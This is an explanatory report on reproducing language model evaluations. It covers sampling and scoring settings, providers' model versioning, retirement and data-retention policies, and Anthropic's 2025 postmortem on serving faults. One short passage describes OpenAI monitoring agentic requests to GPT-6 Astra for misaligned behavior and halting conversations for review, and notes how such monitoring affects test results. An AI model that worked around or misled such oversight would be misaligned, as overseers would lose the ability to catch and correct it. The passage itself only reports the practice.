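# Reproducing language model evaluations: changing and retired hosted models, and the hardware cost of open weights

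## What has to stay the same for a test to be repeatable

In a language model evaluation, a researcher gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. Companies, universities and government institutes use the scores to compare models, track progress and estimate risks such as misuse for cyberattacks. A score is more useful if others can repeat the test and get the same result, but this is often difficult with language models. Many of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, where the owner can change a model, reassign its name to a newer one or shut it down. Other models come as files that anyone can download and keep, but the largest need more graphics memory than most researchers have. The score also depends on many things besides the model.

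### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is a simple example. Test software puts each question and its four options into a prompt template, which contains fixed instructions on the task and the answer format. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights (also called parameters), the numbers produced by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a stop marker or reaches an output limit. Temperature sets how random the pick is; at zero, the software always takes the most probable token. A scoring program then looks for the chosen letter in the answer and checks it against the key.

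Some tests compare logprobs instead of having the model write an answer. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible next token, and the test counts the option with the highest logprob as the model's answer. When a task has no short answer, a second language model may grade the response. In agentic tests, where the model works through a task in many steps, a program called a scaffold supplies the tools and instructions.

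Laboratories handle even the simple steps differently. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt template, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the group ran the open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has 198 questions, too few to distinguish a spread of that size from chance.

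Other settings distort scores far more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the output limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The lower score is plainly implausible, but the 51.55% at a limit of 256 tokens is more misleading because it looks like the score of a mediocre model, even though the software had cut off 59% of the answers. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also need enough tokens for that reasoning, called a reasoning budget. In a run with reasoning switched on, the same model used all 256 tokens before reaching an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

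Scoring can distort a result just as badly. Verma applied three rules for finding the final number to the same set of answers and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The loosest rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three ways of scoring one model gave 75% to 77%, while a fourth, which read the logprobs at the wrong position, gave 21%. The same error lowered a second model's score by 12.6 points and a third's by only 1.6, so there is no standard correction. Scaffolds also affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

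The remaining parts are on the server. A company may put a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's question, and filters may block or alter the answer. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that an outsider then cannot separate the model's behavior from that of the product around it. Another part is the serving stack, meaning the software, numerical precision and chips that turn weights into answers. Quantization lowers the precision by storing weights in fewer bits, which saves memory.

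Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same and changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In the extreme case, one model's score on the school mathematics test changed by 16.6 points. Three of their five models changed by less than half a point on the same test, but nobody could have predicted which ones would be stable.

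### Who controls each part

How much an evaluator can keep constant depends on where the model runs. The three relevant arrangements are a proprietary model served by its owner, an open-weight model served by a third party, and an open-weight model run on hardware the evaluator controls.

A proprietary model has parameters that its owner does not release, so outsiders can use it only through the owner's service or a licensed partner. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A host is a company that runs a model on its own servers and answers requests, whether or not it made the model. An endpoint is one named model at one host.

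| Part of the test | Proprietary model at its owner's endpoint | Open-weight model at a third-party host | Open-weight model on the evaluator's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, prompt template, scaffold, scoring | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Weights and tokenizer | Owner | Host, which chooses the copy it loads | Evaluator, from a saved copy |
| Hidden system prompt and filters | Owner | Host | Evaluator |
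| Temperature, output limit, reasoning budget | Evaluator, within the owner's limits | Evaluator, within the host's limits | Evaluator, within the hardware's limits |
| Serving stack, including quantization | Owner | Host | Evaluator |
| How long the model stays available | Owner | Host, though other hosts may offer it | Evaluator |

A model's name at its owner's endpoint can refer to either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version with its own identifier, which often includes a date, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had three dated versions under one general name when they wrote. Tests run under the same alias in May and December may therefore have measured different models. A silent change is a change in what an endpoint returns that the provider did not tell users about.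 Retirement is the date after which a hosted model no longer answers requests, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

Providers set their own rules on model versions and retirement, and they use "retention" in two unrelated senses. Model retention is how long a provider keeps a model version available or preserved. Data retention is how long it keeps customers' prompts and the model's outputs, which matters to anyone with secret test questions.

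Using a third-party host for an open-weight model removes part of the problem. The weights are public, so the model can remain available after any one company drops it, and the evaluator can read the tokenizer and the intended prompt format. But the evaluator cannot see what software the host uses or whether it loads the weights at full precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' AI institutes, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities", and tells evaluators to record which provider they used.

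Evaluators can keep everything in the table the same if they run the model on their own machines, bought or rented. They must pay for the hardware, above all for enough VRAM, the memory on a graphics processor, which must hold the weights and working data for fast inference. The International Network considers degraded serving a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves, for instance because of a faulty engine or a badly set template. It advises them to compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores before going further. A developer can also update or remove public weights, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest noting the date and source of the download and keeping a copy.

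### Same text, same score or same conclusion

People may mean different things when they ask whether a test "reproduces". The strictest meaning is getting the same text again, character for character. This is useful for finding a fault or auditing a particular answer. It requires every part of the system to stay fixed, including the parts of the serving stack that make identical requests return different outputs. Michaelov and colleagues note that commercial services do not offer fully deterministic generation, even where users can set the temperature.

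A looser aim is to get the same score within error, which allows different wording and some different answers as long as the average stays about the same. An even looser aim is to reach the same conclusion, for example that one model writes better code than another. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, makes nearly the same distinctions for science in general, between reproducing an experiment's outcome, its analysis and its interpretation. He counts an experiment as reproduced if independent investigators, following the original documentation, reach the same conclusion, even when their raw outcomes differ. He uses "repeatability" to mean rerunning one's own experiment under unchanged conditions.

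*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), an attempt to repeat published software engineering studies, starts from the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions. Reproducibility means a different team using the same measuring system, and replicability means a different team using a different one. Repeating a study on a hosted commercial model fits neither definition, because the model may have changed in the meantime without either team choosing to change it.

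A conclusion about which model is better can hold even when scores change considerably, provided the models are far apart. In Pape and colleagues' data, the models ranked in the same order as under the reference software in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception involved two models with similar scores on GPQA-Diamond. Under the reference software, Qwen3 4B scored 35.86% and a small DeepSeek model scored 33.33%. Under another engine, Qwen3 4B scored 35.35% and the DeepSeek model scored 35.86%, a difference of one question out of 198.

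A conclusion can also fail because the analysis changed, even if the weights were saved and every output is the same. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then audited the ranking. Several of the results depended on undocumented choices in the analysis, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.

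### How far two runs can differ by chance

Whoever settles for the same score within error has to know how large the error is. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. If the answers are independent draws, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the long-run average, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points.

The difference between two independent runs includes the error of both. If each run has a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. When the model hasn't changed, 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which is about 5 points. A drop from 80% in March to 76% in June is within that range, so it doesn't show that the model changed.

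This calculation follows Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, in treating the 500 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, an assumption that does not hold for a rerun. The 1.8 points therefore reflect both which questions landed in the test and which answers the model happened to give. In Miller's notation, the variance of the score is (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n, where x is the model's chance of getting a question right, σ² is the variance of its answers to one question, and n is the number of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. A second run uses the same 500 questions, so only prediction noise can make its score differ from the first.

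How much that shrinks the expected gap depends on how the 80% is spread across the questions. If the model has an 80% chance on every question, the gap doesn't shrink, and two runs can still differ by 5 points. If it always gets the same 350 questions right and the same 50 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 100, the average is still 80%. But only those 100 results can change between runs, and 95% of reruns fall within about 2.8 points of each other. If it always gets the same 400 right and the other 100 wrong, every run scores exactly 80%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) likewise separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and finds the simple error bar too wide for the fixed benchmark.

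Real tests fall at various points in this range. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a simple scaffold, and its standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, half of the 2.2 that the independent-draws formula gives. Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% with another scaffold, and its standard deviation was 1.8 points, nearly the 1.9 that the formula gives. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but reusing the same questions can evidently reduce the variation between runs a lot or hardly at all. Across all configurations, the difference between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

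Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to make a test repeatable. The Qwen3-32B figures above come from runs at temperature zero. The setting can also change what the test measures. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and prefers asking each question several times, which divides the prediction part of the variance by the number of answers per question.

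An evaluator learns more from comparing the runs question by question than from comparing two totals. For the model with 100 coin-toss questions, about 50 answers will flip between two runs, roughly as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If 33 flip to wrong and 17 to right, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is well inside the 5-point band. But an imbalance of 16 among 50 flips is about 2.3 times its standard deviation, and chance produces one at least that large in that direction only about one time in sixty.

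Even a clear change in score shows only that something in the chain probably changed, and the weights are one of many possible causes. In Epoch AI's trials, some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits, and the scoring rule counted each refusal as a wrong answer, which lowered the scores even though no model had changed. A steady score is weak evidence that nothing changed, because answers that go from right to wrong can be offset by others that go from wrong to right. Pape and colleagues often found that two engines disagreed on many more individual answers than the gap between their scores suggested.

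## What providers promise about versions, retirement and stored data

When a score changes by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has to ask whether the provider changed something. The provider's commitments about what it will keep the same, and for how long, partly answer that question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules on model names, retirement and stored data. They use similar terms, but their rules differ considerably, and during 2025 and 2026 the companies mostly moved toward giving shorter notice and letting users control fewer settings.

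### Which names stay fixed

Anthropic makes the plainest commitment. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one version, Anthropic does not update that version's weights or configuration, and any new version gets a new ID. But the format of the IDs has changed. Up to the 4.5 generation, a snapshot had a date in its name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, the names have no dates, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot even though it looks like the older alias. The alias probably caused no confusion for Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have had only one snapshot. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two for Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June and October 2024, so if a paper gives only the general name, readers can't tell which one it tested.

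Even when a model's weights are fixed, the provider can change the rest of the serving system. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change under the same model ID, and tells users who notice a difference that an infrastructure update "is the most likely cause". It describes the differences as minor, but they may not be minor for a benchmark, since a stricter classifier can block answers that used to get through.

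Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other developers' models on its Azure cloud, promised slightly more in its rules as of May 2026. Under those rules, a model's weights and programming interface are fixed once it is generally available, meaning ready for production use rather than in preview, and security patches to the runtime "don't affect outputs". The promise about outputs covers only security patches, so it does not rule out a new inference engine, which Pape and colleagues found can change scores on its own.

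OpenAI's model names are harder to interpret because an undated name may be either a snapshot or an alias. GPT-5 had a general name, gpt-5, and a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. In OpenAI's lists of supported models, GPT-5.5 still has a date (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23), but the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families do not. The name gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

OpenAI intends its chat-latest alias to change models over time. It introduced the alias in May 2026, pointing to the model ChatGPT used at the time, and repointed it in June, August and October. A benchmark score for chat-latest therefore describes the model ChatGPT was using when the test was run. OpenAI recommends other models for production use and offers chat-latest for trying out the latest changes.

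As of July 2026, Google sorts its model names into four types. A stable name points to a specific model, and stable models "usually don't change". A preview name points to a model that Google may withdraw with two weeks' notice. Experimental models come with no promise of stability. A "latest" name moves to each new release of a given type of model after two weeks' notice by email, and the new release can be stable, preview or experimental. For example, Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

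Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers, has its own "auto-updated aliases", which always point to the latest stable version. The 2.0 generation used different names for the alias and the version, such as gemini-2.0-flash for the alias and gemini-2.0-flash-001 for the version. In May 2026, Google listed the alias and version of each 2.5 model under the same name, so evaluators had no separate name for the fixed version of gemini-2.5-pro.

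### How much notice users get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialized variants, such as coding or deep-research versions, and notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. OpenAI may give less notice in any of these cases for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, announcing on 11 June 2026 that the model would shut down on 11 December. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later, although neither is a specialized variant or a preview. OpenAI's list of retirements gives no safety or compliance reason for this. Later that month, a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained about the missing notice in a thread title.

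Anthropic has shortened the minimum notice it gives before retiring a model. In an earlier version of *Model Deprecations*, dated by its contents to autumn 2024, Anthropic promised six months' notice and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. It promised only 60 days for the Claude 1 family because few customers still used it. By late 2026, it promised 60 days for all publicly released models.

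The company's table of past retirements shows that its notice periods got shorter around mid-2025. It announced the retirement of Claude 2 in January 2025 with 181 days' notice, and that of Claude Opus 3 in June with 189. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 76 days' notice on 13 August, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 114. Every announcement since then has given 60 to 62 days.

Anthropic still gives each current model a date before which it does not plan to retire the model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the date is 9 November 2027. The column heading now reads "tentative", which is weaker than "guaranteed", but a team that starts work with a new Claude model can plan on about a year. Older models have less time left before their dates, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026, so Anthropic could retire it at any time with 60 days' notice.

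Google sets minimum notice periods in writing for preview models and the "latest" aliases, but its naming rules set none for stable models. On 18 September 2026 it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but stated that they were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash with effect from 1 December, which was 29 days' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements. Google gave less notice for newer models. It announced the end of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its changelog on the day it took effect, and it gave two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model when it came out in October.

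### How long models last

The table below shows how long each model was available, calculated from the published dates. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the count starts at the date in the snapshot's name, which can be a few days or weeks before the release. For Google, it starts at the release date.

| Model | Start | End of service | Lifespan | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
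| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
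| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the changelog |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

These are selected cases, and the Gemini rows refer to Google's API for developers, not to Google Cloud. A lifespan of 12 to 17 months is short for academic work. A team may need six months to run and write up a study, and peer review can take another six. A reader who then wants to repeat the work may have a few months left, or none. If a model lasts eight weeks, the original team may not have time to finish its experiments.

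An outside team also has less time than the end date suggests, because providers often close a model to new users first. On Azure, a generally available model normally lasts 18 months, but only existing customers can use it after the first 12. Microsoft applies this rule by subscription, so a new subscription doesn't qualify even if it belongs to an existing customer's organization. Google blocks new access on Google Cloud one month before retirement. In September, it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models in the same way, more than two months before their end date. In each case, the original team can still repeat its own test, but a new independent team, whose check would be more useful, can't get access.

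Providers use "deprecated" both for models that still work and for models that don't. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a deprecated model answers requests until its shutdown date. Google was already sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash elsewhere when it deprecated the model. In Microsoft's documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers, but in the status field that software reads, "Deprecated" means the model is no longer available. A script that checks whether a test is still repeatable has to account for these differences.

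### Errors, redirects and separate calendars

When a provider receives a request for a retired model, it can either return an error or pass the request to another model and return that model's answer. Redirecting the request avoids an outage for customers with a running product, but it is worse than an error for an evaluator, because the test appears to work and produces a score under the wrong model's name.

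Anthropic returns an error for requests to a retired model, and OpenAI states that models it has shut down no longer accept requests through the standard API. Google has moved toward redirects in its developer API. It announced a shutdown when it retired the Gemini 2.0 models in June 2026. But since 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot, it has routed requests for gemini-2.5-flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the new models' prices. The substitutes are from a different generation and product line. "Pro" was Google's name for its larger models, "Flash" for faster and cheaper ones, and "Flash-Lite" for the cheapest.

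After this redirect, old test scripts that use sampling settings or a numerical reasoning budget may run into an error. Google warns that the new models no longer accept sampling settings and that they replace the numerical budget with a choice of levels. A script that only sends a plain question and reads the answer, as the most basic benchmarks do, uses neither setting, so it will probably run as before but return another model's answers.

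Microsoft automatically upgrades retiring models on Azure's standard deployments, as it did on 31 March 2026, when it replaced two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. Customers can switch off the automatic upgrade, but the deployment then stops working when the model is retired. Customers who pay for reserved capacity have to move their deployments themselves. For anyone who runs repeated tests, switching off the automatic upgrade is the right choice.

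The same episode shows that a model can have several retirement dates. Microsoft stopped serving the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on those deployments nine and a half months before OpenAI's shutdown date. Microsoft plans to serve fine-tuned copies of that snapshot, which customers have trained further on their own data, until October 2027, while OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned copies at the same time as the model they came from.

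Retirement dates for Claude models also depend on the platform. Anthropic sets the dates for its own API and the cloud services it operates, but Amazon's Bedrock and the Google-managed version on Google Cloud have their own. Dates can also differ between Google's own services. Its developer API stopped serving Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash on 8 October 2026, yet on 16 November Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both as supported by a new Google Cloud service. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked about a similar mismatch, in which Google's developer pages gave no shutdown date for the model and its cloud pages gave 20 October 2026.

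Services retire models on separate schedules, so evaluators may still find a model on one service after another has retired it. But moving a test to another service also changes the serving stack and possibly the filters.

### Settings that users can no longer control

An evaluation can't be repeated exactly if the old request no longer works, even if the model is still available. Temperature, top-k and top-p were standard sampling settings in evaluation scripts for years, but all three companies have begun to withdraw them. Top-k limits the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

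Anthropic removed the three settings in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes any of them. Older API versions return an error only if the value differs from the default and the model is Claude Mythos Preview or belongs to the 4.7 generation or later. An evaluator can still run Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero by requesting an older API version, but cannot do the same with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, but a prompt can't replace a sampling rule in a repeated test. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rejects custom values for temperature and top-p.

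Runs at temperature zero already differed from one another, so losing that setting matters less than it might seem. But a study that reported results at temperature zero can't be repeated under the same conditions on these newer models, and evaluators can no longer use temperature to find out how much of the variation comes from sampling. They can only ask each question several times at the provider's default temperature, which costs more.

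GPT-6 Astra also does not return logprobs, according to OpenAI, so evaluators have to use written answers for any test normally scored by logprobs.

Control over reasoning has also become coarser. GPT-6 Astra has no option to switch reasoning off. Google offers four reasoning levels for Gemini 4 Neon and returns an error if a request sets a budget in tokens. Providers can change what a level such as "high" means over time, whereas a budget of 8,000 tokens stays fixed.

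Monitoring can also affect the results of long agentic tests. OpenAI monitors some GPT-6 Astra requests for signs of misaligned behavior during agent work, and it can stop a conversation for review. A stopped run is weak evidence of whether the model could have finished the task, and a change in the monitor could alter the success rate even if the model stays the same.

To help with reproducibility, OpenAI added a "seed" parameter to its API in November 2023. It said it would make its best effort to return the same output when a user repeated a request with the same seed, but could not guarantee identical results. Each response also carried a "system_fingerprint", a code for the backend configuration, so that users could see when the configuration had changed. Neither feature is on OpenAI's current list of features due for shutdown, but the newest models may still not support them. A seed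 can at best fix the random draws, and the rest of the serving stack can still change.

OpenAI is also ending fine-tuning on its self-service platform. Some safety research depends on training a hosted model on a narrow set of examples and studying how its behavior changes elsewhere. Since May 2026 OpenAI has refused training jobs from organizations that had never run one, so a team at such an organization can't repeat another team's training there. After 6 January 2027, active customers won't be able to start new jobs either. Existing fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models.

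### Preserved weights and continued access

Anthropic lists among the drawbacks of retiring models that "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies", but says it needs the capacity for new models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) sets out steps to limit the harm. The main one, which Häggström quotes in *On model weight preservation*, is a promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From the publication of the commitments onward, the promise also covers models in significant internal use.

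Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with serving them, because serving requires processors that are ready to run the model. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. This is a good reason not to serve every old model to everyone, but a weaker reason to deny researchers slow, occasional access to a few.

The promise to keep the weights makes a future check possible, which deletion would permanently rule out, but it does not by itself let anyone outside the company run a test. Anthropic "hopes" to make past models publicly available again at some point and gives no date. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model, retired in January 2026, as the first to go through the company's full retirement process, and again lists limits on research among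 the downsides of retirement. Even if the company brought an old model back, reproducing old scores would also require the old tokenizer, system prompt and serving software, or something close to them, and the promise as Häggström quotes it mentions only weights.

OpenAI makes no comparable promise in its deprecation policy, but in some cases a developer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning servers reserved for that customer. OpenAI publishes no price or conditions and refers customers to its sales team. This could be worth paying for if a large company has a product built on the old model. A university group that wants to rerun 500 questions once would have to reserve a whole deployment, and so would a reader who wanted to check the result. Google describes retired models on Google Cloud as permanently deactivated.

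### How long prompts and outputs are stored

Evaluators with secret test questions want the provider to delete the questions quickly, but those who store test definitions and results on the provider's platform want the provider to keep them.

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not used API data for training unless the customer opts in. It keeps logs to detect abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Some features also store data in order to work, and their data storage varies widely.

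| OpenAI feature | Abuse logs | Other stored content | Eligible for zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions (the older text interface) | 30 days | None by default | Yes |
| Responses (the newer interface) | 30 days | 30 days by default | Yes |
| Batches (bulk requests) | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Files | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Evals (OpenAI's own testing tool) | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
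| Conversations | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it | No |

The features that suit evaluators best also retain the most data. Sending a thousand test questions as a batch is convenient, but OpenAI stores the questions until someone deletes them. If an evaluator sends the same questions one at a time through Chat Completions, OpenAI keeps them only in the 30-day log.

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses after it has processed a request. OpenAI grants this only to approved customers, and the unsuitable features in the table still store data even for them. OpenAI also retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. With written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.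 Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag as a likely violation of its policies. This especially affects safety evaluators, because testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon requires the kind of prompts that these classifiers are designed to flag.

Providers have a safety reason for wanting to keep more customer data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, for instance when someone splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. It notes that some recent frontier model deployments have required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on the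 customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal about the type of activity. If this works as described, an evaluator could test a frontier model without handing over the questions, but would have to set up and run the storage.

Anthropic and Google had broadly similar terms in 2025. Anthropic's commercial terms barred it from training on API customers' content, and it normally deleted prompts and outputs within 30 days. Google kept them for 55 days to detect abuse. It did not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but it could use prompts from the free tier, and human reviewers could read them. The free tier still exists, and Releasebot's copy of the announcements shows Google adding Gemini 4 Hydrogen to it in November 2026. Anyone planning to run a private benchmark on it should read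 the current terms first. Storage can depend on the feature at Google too. When Google Cloud customers accept a delay in exchange for a discount, Google keeps the state of each exchange for seven days.

### Leaked questions and lost records

Secret test questions can end up in the training data of a later model. That model may then answer from memory, and its score would overstate its ability. Its score also couldn't be compared fairly with those of older models, which weren't trained on the questions. Answers can also leak when an evaluator uses a hosted model as a grader, because each grading request usually contains the question, the response and the correct answer.

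Researchers have already given OpenAI a large amount of benchmark data that it could use for training. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared how the researchers had accessed the models with OpenAI's data policy at the time. They found that researchers had exposed the models to some 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in about a year. Much of this exposure came through the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI could use conversations for training. OpenAI had stopped using API data for training by default in March 2023. The study counted the samples OpenAI was free to train on, but could not show which ones it did train on or how much any score rose as a result.

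Current API terms bar providers from training on test questions in the way the study described, provided that the evaluator uses a paid API, does not opt in to data sharing and keeps the questions off consumer products. The evaluator still has to trust the provider to follow those terms, because an outsider can't inspect the training data. A colleague could also expose a question by pasting it into a free chatbot. Zero data retention reduces the risk further, since a provider can't later train on text that it no longer has.

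A more mundane risk is that customers lose records they stored with a provider. The Evals tool let customers define tests, run them and view the results on OpenAI's website. OpenAI also let customers store prompts on its servers and call them by an identifier. On 3 June 2026 it announced that both services would close on 30 November. It directed Evals users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, and told customers with stored prompts to move them into their own code. Under OpenAI's data rules, Evals content is kept "until deleted", but that doesn't guarantee customers can reach it after the closure. OpenAI says of its video service, which it shut down in September, that the old retention periods "do not promise download access after shutdown".

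A published test is particularly fragile if it relies on a prompt stored with the provider. If a script contains only the prompt's identifier, nobody can recover the wording from the script once the service has closed, even if the model is still running. Results that exist only on a provider's dashboard can be lost in the same way. Saved outputs become more useful after a model is retired, because they are then the only evidence of how it behaved. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked whether anyone had kept outputs, logs or benchmark data from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

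## What providers have reported about changes and faults

A provider's rules describe what it intends to keep the same, but they don't cover mistakes and often leave out the software around the model. The evidence on both comes largely from status notices, changelogs and postmortems (engineering reports on the cause of a fault) that companies have published after something went wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic published an unusually detailed postmortem on three faults that had made Claude's answers worse without any change to the models' names or weights.

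### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Some Claude users began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent in late August, and Anthropic then investigated and found three separate faults that overlapped in time. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs) and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so a fault in one part of the system can affect only some requests.

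The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for a coming version that could take in one million tokens of text at once. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial digest of the report, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

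The second fault came from a bad configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. Answers to English questions could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault involved a fast approximate method that Anthropic used on TPUs to find the most probable candidates for the next token. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then identify different ones, and the most probable token could drop out of the candidates. Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that this sometimes happened at temperature zero, and added a workaround. On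 26 August 2025, it deployed new code meant to remove the cause and removed the workaround.

The workaround had been hiding a different bug. The approximate method returned completely wrong candidates for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and whether the bug appeared could depend on unrelated things, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

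| Fault | Models affected | Period | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to mid-September | All three, mainly Anthropic's own |
| Improbable tokens in the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic's own |
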